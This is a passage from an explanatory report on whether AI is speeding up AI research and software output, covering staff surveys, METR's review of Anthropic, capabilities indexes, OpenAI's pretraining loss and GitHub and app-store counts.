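These answers imply smaller gains than the surveys do. A team that loses 40% of its people breaks even if those who remain become 1.67 times as productive. If agents made people four times as productive, the team could lose 75% and still break even. Under Greenblatt's rule, losing 30% of the compute would cancel out an uplift of only about 1.3 times for researchers, or about 1.2 times for research overall.

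The calculation leaves out several things that would lower the answers. A team loses knowledge when colleagues leave, and most people dislike trading colleagues for software. Agents also need compute to be useful, so giving up 30% of it reduces the value of the agents the team keeps. On the other hand, nobody had to make the trade, so respondents could name a large number without consequence. The answers suggest that agents are worth a good deal to OpenAI's researchers, but they also give reason to doubt that agents multiply output by four or more.

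In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career engineer. This sets only a lower limit on the model's value, which could be slightly more than an engineer's or many times more. An engineer also takes time to manage, which may have affected the answers.

METR also asked its respondents how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median was 29% of that month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate the salaries, and because employers receive most of the benefit when their staff produce more.

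A test would be more reliable if people's answers had consequences for them. METR suggests taking away respondents' AI tools for a month with some probability, so that they have a reason to answer accurately. A company could go further and let teams trade agent time, compute and new hires within a fixed budget. Their choices would show how much an agent is worth compared with a person or a chip, an estimate that the disputed models of research also require.

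### Who decides what outsiders see

AI companies have reasons to exaggerate the gains and to play them down. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, so reporting that their own researchers rely on them is good advertising. But a company that reports AI doubling the pace of its research may face calls for stricter safeguards. OpenAI's November report is more credible because it includes unfavorable results, such as the 25% success rate on inference code.

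Both companies say they want AI developers to publish such data regularly. Their figures are currently hard to compare because OpenAI reports spending and success by length of task, while Anthropic reports lines of code and the share of work that Claude leads. OpenAI also counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as researchers, so its median researcher may not design experiments.

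Outsiders have had little chance to check the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey. Anthropic had shared some of this material with METR. Infobae reports that METR later spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's work from the inside to assess independently whether AI is speeding up the company's research.

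## Measurements of whether AI progress has sped up

After its 11-week review, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Given a good enough measure, anyone can check the first claim by comparing this year's rate of improvement with last year's. The second is much harder to establish because it also requires estimating how fast the models would have improved without AI's help.

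### How a capabilities index works

A single benchmark can't measure progress for long, because models typically go from failing it to solving nearly all of it within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks, so newer ones can measure progress when older ones no longer can. Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on nearly 40 benchmarks and that each model needs scores on at least four.

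The method, called item response theory, also lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, k:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If k is 0.1, a model 10 points above that should score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%. A program then looks for the values of C, D and k that best fit all the known scores at once.

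Suppose a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and k is 0.1 for both. The model is 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 30 points harder. A later model that scores 73% on the new benchmark is 20 points better than the earlier model. It would score about 98% on the old benchmark, where further progress would barely change the score.

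The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, and don't affect whether progress seems to speed up, but the shape of the curve does. If k for the new benchmark were really 0.05, the rise from 27% to 73% would count as 40 points instead of 20, and progress would seem twice as fast just because the tests had changed. The program estimates k from the data, but the estimate is unreliable when few models have taken both tests.

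No one can check that a step from 130 to 140 on an index is the same size as a step from 150 to 160. The time horizon has a similar problem. If it goes from 1 to 2 to 4 hours in successive years, its growth is steady when counted in doublings but accelerates when counted in hours. Test designers also tend to pick tasks that are hard but not impossible for current models, which could distort several measures in the same way. Agreement between an index and the time horizon is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

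Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link it to Epoch's public data, so a score on one index can't be compared directly with a score on the other. To check whether progress has sped up, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later period, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9.

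### An earlier acceleration without much help from AI

Progress had already sped up once before AI could do much research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster around April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both changes came roughly when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, in September 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. AI companies were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning, in which models practice on graded tasks after pretraining. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

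Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up on four measures. It fitted several kinds of curve to past results, some straight and some accelerating, and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, because a more flexible curve nearly always fits the points used to draw it. Three of the measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML V2, did not.

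AI assistance is a poor explanation for that acceleration. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools made researchers faster, and doubts that the tools sped up anyone at an AI company before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, both released in September 2025. This is consistent with METR's trial in early 2025, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. So a near doubling of the pace isn't by itself a sign that AI has begun to improve AI.

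Popst also suspects that the faster pace is temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. Suppose a company spends 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. It can easily increase that amount tenfold a year for two years, but by then reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, and the company needs more chips to increase it further. Capabilities would improve quickly for two years and then more slowly, even if researchers worked at the same speed throughout.

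### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a review its staff worked on from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

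The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it received. Besides code counts and staff surveys, this included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute for each kind of work
- spending on AI agents over time
- staff numbers, and records of which people had contributed to which advances

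METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information.

The public can see much less. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that they depended partly on the removed evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

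This fear is reasonable, but it means outsiders have only one published trend and METR's opinion of evidence they can't see. METR says the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data.

| What METR estimated | Best guess | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the AECI since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
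| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Very large |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making about two years' worth of progress in one year. The interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing, and METR gives a wider range for its overall judgement.

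Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

Without the unreleased models, the results could reflect a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 9 points at once. Progress that year is 1.9 times the normal rate, but the next year the index rises by only 10 points again. The public data looked a little like this, with a jump at Claude Mythos and fairly ordinary progress otherwise. The unreleased models continued to improve at the faster rate, which is evidence against a single jump.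 Still, three models in about four months are too few to show how long the new rate will last.

### How much of it was AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs got bigger, which contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, but their growth didn't speed up. This finding doesn't cover the chips that Anthropic uses for experiments or for running agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in Anthropic's total compute spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

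METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, and AI's share had grown since then. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The effect on research must be larger, because some of the progress comes from bigger training runs. If those contributed half of the old rate and still contribute the same amount, AI has made research itself about twice as fast.

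This is somewhat more than Anthropic had acknowledged. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident that the speedup was below twofold, because its models were getting nearly perfect results on its most concrete tests. METR reviewed both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

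The visible evidence for the 80% figure is fairly thin, though the best evidence may be in the redacted parts. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. In polls, staff reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, as Infobae reports, and individuals can become more productive without the whole company speeding up as much. Staff also said that AI mostly helped people do research and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more.

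METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and found none likely to block further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the most pessimistic models of research, because if a shortage of chips for experiments were already a severe limit, we would expect extra AI labour to have achieved little. But it doesn't show that the elasticity of substitution is high, since even with an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can double before it reaches its ceiling. METR changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it received more detailed data, and was not confident in its final view.

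### Why the estimate could be too low or too high

METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives three reasons the true acceleration could be larger. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and an average since October 2025 would partly hide this. AI may soon take over more research tasks and speed up progress further. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

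The summary also gives three reasons in the other direction. METR may have paid too little attention to causes other than AI. The AECI consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could rise quickly while research taste hardly changes. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

An unusually slow baseline period could greatly inflate the measured speedup. If progress in that period was a quarter below the normal rate, recent progress is only 1.4 times the normal rate instead of 1.9. The baseline may have been slow because Anthropic had no reasoning model on the market for 11 of the 19 months in METR's baseline period. It released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. At Epoch's rates of 6 points a year without reasoning and 14 with it, progress over those 19 months would average 9.4 points a year. Progress of 14 points a year since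 then would be 1.5 times as fast, even if AI had not sped up the work.

This calculation is crude because Epoch's rates cover the whole industry and use a different index, and because Anthropic's models improved quickly in 2024 without reasoning. METR also had the internal history and knew about the possible problem. But 1.5 is the lower end of METR's interval, so a late start with reasoning models could account for a substantial part of the measured acceleration.

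METR had expected little acceleration. It reasoned that ideas get harder to find and that progress depends on compute, so a large speedup would need some other input to grow enormously. Most of the project's staff changed their minds after seeing the data, though some disagreement remained.

### A smaller change at OpenAI

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. That is only 1.17 times Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference may not be real, because OpenAI's models score higher on the internal version than on Epoch's.

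The increase at Anthropic may look so much larger partly because Anthropic started from a slower pace. The indexes also contain different tests. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents could start a feedback loop. But if AI has improved mostly at coding, an index full of coding tasks will exaggerate the general acceleration.

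A long average can also make a recent change hard to see. If models improved at 14 points a year for 12.5 months and then at twice that rate for 2.5 months, the 15-month average would be 16.3 points a year. OpenAI's agents began to do more hours of work than its people only in June 2026, so an effect on finished models might have come too late to show up clearly in the average.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

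Benchmarks test a model after all its training, while pretraining loss measures only the first stage. Companies can use the same test of pretraining loss for years because it doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, gives the company's record of this loss since GPT-3.5.

The test uses text that the model didn't see in training, in this case OpenAI's own code. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss at that point is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. Log-perplexity is the average loss over all tokens. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and measures how many equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between.

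| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began to produce major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects the next new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

METR (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This roughly matches the published figures, in which the loss fell by less than 0.1 between GPT-3.5 and the end of 2025, then by around 0.14 in less than a year.

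The factor of seven depends heavily on a long period of little change in the middle. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took about a year, and the latest fall is perhaps twice as fast as that.

OpenAI's pretraining growth paused for good reasons unrelated to a shortage of programmers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in October 2025, explains that OpenAI had too few chips to keep scaling up its pretraining runs at the old rate. A run that continued the trend might have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve models through later training, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's researchers expected growth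 to resume with GPT-6, once there were more data centres. Outsiders were therefore already predicting renewed growth before anyone could see AI's effect on OpenAI's research.

More compute may not fully explain the speed of the fall, though, because under standard scaling laws each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Some loss is unavoidable, since even a perfect model can't predict every token. If the unavoidable loss is 0.4, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 cuts the avoidable loss from 0.50 to 0.36. If each tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the remaining avoidable loss, this cut takes more than a thousand times the compute, and better algorithms must account for most of it. If each tenfold increase removes 30%, about eight times the compute is enough. OpenAI doesn't know the unavoidable loss and didn't publish the compute for each model, so outsiders can't tell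 which rate is closer to the truth.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. But it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. This agrees with the researchers who credited Codex with some of the pretraining ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Could the fall in loss be an artefact?

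The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company made its measurements. One possible problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 950. A model that predicts the whole file equally well has a loss of 0.90 per token with the old tokenizer and about 0.95 with the new one, because each token contains more text. If OpenAI did not correct for such a change, the graph could hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and make the later acceleration look too large.

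But a tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain a steep fall in 2026, though a change in the training data might. If OpenAI started training on much more code, its models would get better at predicting code faster than they improved in general. OpenAI warns that differences in training data make it hard to compare companies, and the same problem could affect comparisons between two models from one company. OpenAI also admits that the held-out data set is small. Thezvi thinks an artefact is possible but doubts that it explains the graph.

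Microsoft has since measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This doesn't rule out an artefact, but it shows that companies can compare their models this way. Microsoft suggests that companies with different tokenizers report the loss per byte of text, since the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits it.

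Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the large capability gains from reasoning in writing, so it barely moved in 2024 and 2025 while the ECI rose quickly. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but OpenAI's version of the ECI rose only a little faster than before. The two measures place the acceleration in different years, and neither can replace the other.

### Rival explanations

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
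|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Agent use grew rapidly in 2026, and METR attributes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI | The most informative data are secret, and OpenAI gives automation a smaller role |
| New training methods | Reasoning models explain the 2024 acceleration | Their gains should slow once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute |
| Larger models | Progress jumped with Claude Mythos | Anthropic's later models kept improving at the faster rate |
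| More compute | OpenAI credits it with part of the fall in loss | METR rules out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic |
| A slow baseline | Anthropic got reasoning models late, and OpenAI's pretraining stalled for years | It can't explain a further rise in growth rates during 2026 |

AI assistance is the most plausible main cause at Anthropic in 2026, because METR saw the internal data and had expected to find less. At OpenAI, resuming large pretraining runs looks at least as important. The main cause may differ between the companies because Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its usual rate while OpenAI was recovering from a pause.

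The causes also interact, so a share such as 80% is hard to define. Suppose that AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast and a new training method makes it 1.27 times as fast, so together they make it 1.9 times as fast. Without AI, the company would lose 70% of the gain, and without the new method it would lose 45%, which adds up to 115%. A large share for AI therefore doesn't mean that everything else was unimportant. The shares are even harder to separate if an agent helped to find the new method, or if the company could run so many agents only because it had bought more chips.

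### Data that would separate the causes

A company could measure the effect of better methods directly by training small models with the methods it used in each of the past eight quarters, using the same amount of compute for each. If the loss falls by more between recent quarters than between earlier ones, research has sped up, and larger models or more compute can't be the reason. The company would have to repeat the test at several model sizes because some methods work best at large scale.

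This wouldn't show who or what made the research faster. To find out, the company could randomly choose some teams to use year-old agents for three months while the others use the newest ones, and compare how much compute their discoveries save. The teams with old agents would benefit from what the others found, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of AI. It would also measure only the value of a year's improvement in agents.

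Researchers could learn more if each company published its spending on agents and the training compute, loss per byte and completion date of every large model. They could then check whether progress has sped up most at the companies whose use of agents has grown most, and whether the speedup came before or after the growth in compute. OpenAI has published some of this data. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon release an analysis of how fast its models are improving.

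Some of the explanations also predict different outcomes for 2027. A boost from scaling up reinforcement learning should fade as its compute use approaches that of pretraining. A slow baseline will matter less once researchers can compare 2027 with 2026. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep speeding up as agents improve, unless the company runs into a bottleneck that METR didn't find.

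## Whether faster coding produces more finished software

If coding agents make programmers much faster, more software should be reaching people. Outsiders can count much of it, and many of the records are on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. In an April 2026 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that the site had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026.

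A commit is a set of changes to a project that a programmer saves together. It can correct one spelling mistake or add a payment system. An app may take hundreds of commits, and an agent that saves its work after every small step makes more commits without producing more software.

Most of the 14-fold increase probably comes from comparing a count of commits to public projects with one that includes private projects. The 1 billion matches GitHub's 2025 annual report, *Octoverse*, whose activity figures cover only public projects unless it says otherwise, according to @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」*. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* gives the totals from GitHub's next report, which include private projects, as 12.9 billion commits in 2025 and 34.3 billion in the year to September 2026, or 2.7 times as many. By that count, GitHub already averaged about 250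 million commits a week in 2025, close to the weekly rate of 275 million in Daigle's post.

The steepest rise came later, when commits went from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026). The amount of useful software surely didn't grow two and a half times in a month. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) reports that about 55% of commits since June went into newly created projects, many of which may have no users yet.

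Some of the new code gets further than a commit. Programmers usually propose changes in a pull request, which somebody reviews before merging it into the main version of the project. In September, GitHub merged nearly four times as many pull requests as a year earlier, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. Agents started more than 40% of that month's pull requests, and projects merged 90% of the agents' requests within two weeks, compared with 86% of those with no sign of AI. These merge rates are weaker evidence of quality than they seem, because someone working alone can approve an agent's changes without reading them.

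### Where the gain shrinks

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the best study of what happens between writing code and publishing it, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person in the same week a year earlier, then compared how each person's output changed. Using the previous year kept them from comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately.

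| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | With all AI tools, including agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

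Developers with all the tools changed 17 times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases, which are numbered versions of a project for people to use.

The developers chose when to adopt AI, and people may pick up a new tool just as they start a busy project. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI. Commits rose briefly after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, then returned to normal. After people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits settled about 23% higher. The effect of agents on commits is much larger than either, so when developers chose to adopt them can explain only part of it.

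To explain why the gain shrinks, Demirer and colleagues treat each row of the table as a production step that combines the output of the row above with human effort, using the CES function. The autocomplete results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for the human work of turning it into a product. If the previous step's output becomes A times as large and people put in the same effort as before, this step's output is multiplied by:

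(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If a tool could write unlimited code at no cost, the number of finished files would rise by 59%, commits by 32%, pull requests by 20%, projects by 14% and releases by only 9%. Autocomplete has already raised releases by about 9%.

Agents did better than this formula predicts from their lines of code alone, because they also help with later steps. An agent can open a pull request by itself, for instance. The bottleneck therefore moves towards the release as agents take over more work. The formula also holds human effort fixed at each step, but a programmer who spends less time writing code has more time to test it.

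The number of releases may also understate the gain. A team that publishes a new version every month can include twice as many changes in each one and still publish twelve a year.

### The missing surge of 2025

In September 2025, the programmer Mike Judge argued that if AI made so many developers so productive, there should be a flood of "shovelware", meaning cheap programs produced in bulk (quoted in Searls, 2025, *I've got your shovelware right here*). He found no such flood in his data. He had also believed that AI made him faster until he measured his own work and found no gain, as OSnews' *Vibecoding* recounts. Searls replied that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools were becoming good.

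Six months later, the objection still looked fairly strong. In *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) found no general surge in new packages on PyPI, the main public library of reusable Python code. Among the 15,000 most downloaded packages, only those about AI had sped up greatly, to 21–26 releases in their first year, compared with about 10 for the others. Some of those AI projects may simply have had more money and people.

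In March 2026, people added more than 25,000 packages to PyPI, nearly twice as many as in March 2025. The number of new iPhone apps also rose quickly, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Tilley (2026) and a count for the first half of 2026 in TweakTown (2026).

| New software | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store apps | About 460,000 in 2024 | Nearly 600,000 in 2025, then 560,000 in half of 2026 | Tilley, TweakTown |
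| Android apps, monthly | 42,000 in January 2025 | About 60,000 in 2026 | Demirer and colleagues |
| Chrome browser extensions, monthly | About 5,000 in 2023 | About 13,000 in 2026 | Demirer and colleagues |
| Python packages, monthly | About 13,000 in March 2025 | Over 25,000 in March 2026 | Gallagher and Dimmendaal |

If the first-half pace continues, the App Store will add more new apps this year than its record of 890,000, set in 2016. But firms differ on the size of the increase. Sensor Tower found 84% more new apps in the first quarter than a year earlier, while Appfigures found 60% more, according to MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026).

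*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that new Python packages grew 26% a year before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, 1% a year from then until January 2025, and 23% a year after that. On average, then, the arrival of agents only brought back the old growth rate. On crates.io, the library for the Rust language, growth fell from 39% to 19% and then rose to 123%. Spam and changes in registry rules may affect these figures, and the best-fitting date for the change in growth differs between libraries.

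Judge was probably right about the data he had, but the amount of new software has since surged. That increase is still much smaller than the increase in code.

A new program isn't necessarily finished, either. In autumn 2026, an open-source project called the Craft suite began recreating Photoshop, Word, AutoCAD and nine other commercial programs. In 12 days it grew to 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of its commits credited an AI. Its developers labelled every program alpha or pre-alpha (early test versions) and rated the typical one 50% ready for real work. The remaining work could take much longer than another 12 days. Brooks's rule of thumb set aside half the schedule for testing, and these programs have to open other people's files without damaging them.

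### More apps, but not more use

Demirer and colleagues also measured how much people used new apps in their first three months, by counting ratings on the App Store and downloads for Android and Chrome. Total use of each month's new apps did not rise in any of the three stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

They conclude that the extra apps aren't reaching many people or serving small groups of users better. I would put less weight on the rising share of unused apps, because the total also rose.

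If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 over the same period, the number of apps with at least 10 ratings would still have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. The flat total is harder to dismiss. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether it is flat because the additional apps are worse or because people have limited time for apps and trouble finding new ones.

TechSpot (2026) reports that people with little or no coding experience are making most of the additional apps. MacStories, which reviews apps, says it receives many more than before and hasn't noticed a drop in their quality. But developers who write to reviewers probably take more care than most.

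### Reviewing and maintaining the extra code

Code that people use needs upkeep for years. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the AI code editor, with similar projects that didn't, before and after adoption. Adopters added 28.6% more lines of code on average, but the gain in speed was significant only in the first two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30.3% and code complexity by 41.6%, and both increases lasted. Larger programs produce more warnings, so not all of this is a loss of quality. The study also predates the best current agents, which may write cleaner code and can help tidy up old code.

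Code review has also slowed in companies. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites June 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their pull requests were 154% larger, reviews took 91% longer and bugs rose by 9%. A vendor's comparison of heavy and light users is weak evidence that AI caused these differences, but Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms also found longer reviews after companies adopted agents.

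Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have less control over how many contributions they receive. GitHub has compared the volume of poor AI-written contributions to a denial-of-service attack on human attention, according to @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026). A contributor can produce a change in minutes, but a maintainer may need an hour to find out that it's wrong. Some maintainers now use AI to sort incoming reports and spot duplicates.

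### Software that nobody would have paid for

App stores and package libraries don't include programs that people make only for themselves, and cheap coding may have had its largest effect there. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $100 of AI use today would cost about $8 next year and 60 cents the year after. Malo and colleagues report an even steeper drop on Aider, a coding benchmark, where the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later.

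Suppose a small program would save an office worker 10 minutes a week, or about 8 hours a year, and that the worker's time costs $40 an hour. The program is worth about $320 in its first year. A programmer who charges $100 an hour and needs two days would cost $1,600, so nobody commissions it. If the worker can instead spend an hour instructing an AI agent and checking its work, plus $10 on AI use, the program costs $50 and pays for itself within two months. If the AI cost then falls to $1, the total falls only to $41, because the other $40 is the worker's time.

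Willison collects real cases. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, used Claude Code to build a polished lighting-design app for three people in a few days. He said he could never have justified the time before. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, cleaned up a large data set for a friend and estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for the work. That price probably overstates the work's value, as with METR's "Cadillac tasks", because the friend would presumably never have paid it.

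Surveys suggest that tools built for in-house use are common. Malo and colleagues report that among 13,338 developers in a 2026 survey who build in-house software, 77% write small scripts, 63% make tools for their team, and 19% are replacing a product they used to buy. In a separate McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because agents could help build it.

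National statistics show no shift toward software that US firms make for themselves. Its share of software investment fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025. But the statistics value this software by what firms pay their developers, so the measured value doesn't change if the same staff make twice as many tools. A tool that an accountant makes with an AI agent probably isn't counted.

These throwaway programs matter more to AI research than app stores do. A researcher's script for one experiment is finished with once the experiment has run. It needs no customers, no release and often no maintenance, which avoids much of the loss between writing code and releasing software. The researcher still has to wait for the chips and interpret the result.

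### Adoption at the speed of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, even if the models improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, making useful products, and adopting those products. Adoption takes longest because people have to learn new habits, and organisations have to rearrange their work and satisfy regulators in areas where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines arranged around steam engines.

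The most important shared software does seem to be changing slowly. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found that the share of commits with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Developers don't always declare using AI, so the true share is higher, but it would have to be many times the declared share to match the 80% of new code that Claude writes at Anthropic.

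Security is an example of one step speeding up while the others don't. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The bottleneck moved from finding flaws to patching them. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and publish it, and then every user has to install the new version.

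Suppose the maintainers of a program receive 10 valid reports of flaws a month and can fix 12. AI then raises the number of reports to 50 and the number they can fix to 24. They fix more flaws than before, but the backlog grows by 26 a month. Attackers with similar AI may find those flaws before the maintainers fix them.

Patching has been getting faster. According to GitHub's 2025 report, the average time to fix a critical vulnerability on the platform fell from 37 days to 26. In 2026, projects installed updates for known flaws at about twice the previous year's pace. Agents can do more of this work, but a hospital may still have to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on.

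AI companies can avoid many of these delays because they are their own first users. Their engineers can change their tools within days of getting a new model and ask the people who trained it to fix its faults. Anthropic had no outside customer to persuade, and Claude came to write most of its code in little more than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for the wider economy than for the use of AI to improve AI.

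It still applies to the economic loop, because AI companies will have less money for chips if hospitals, banks and governments adopt AI slowly.

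## Forecasts of how far and how fast the loop could go

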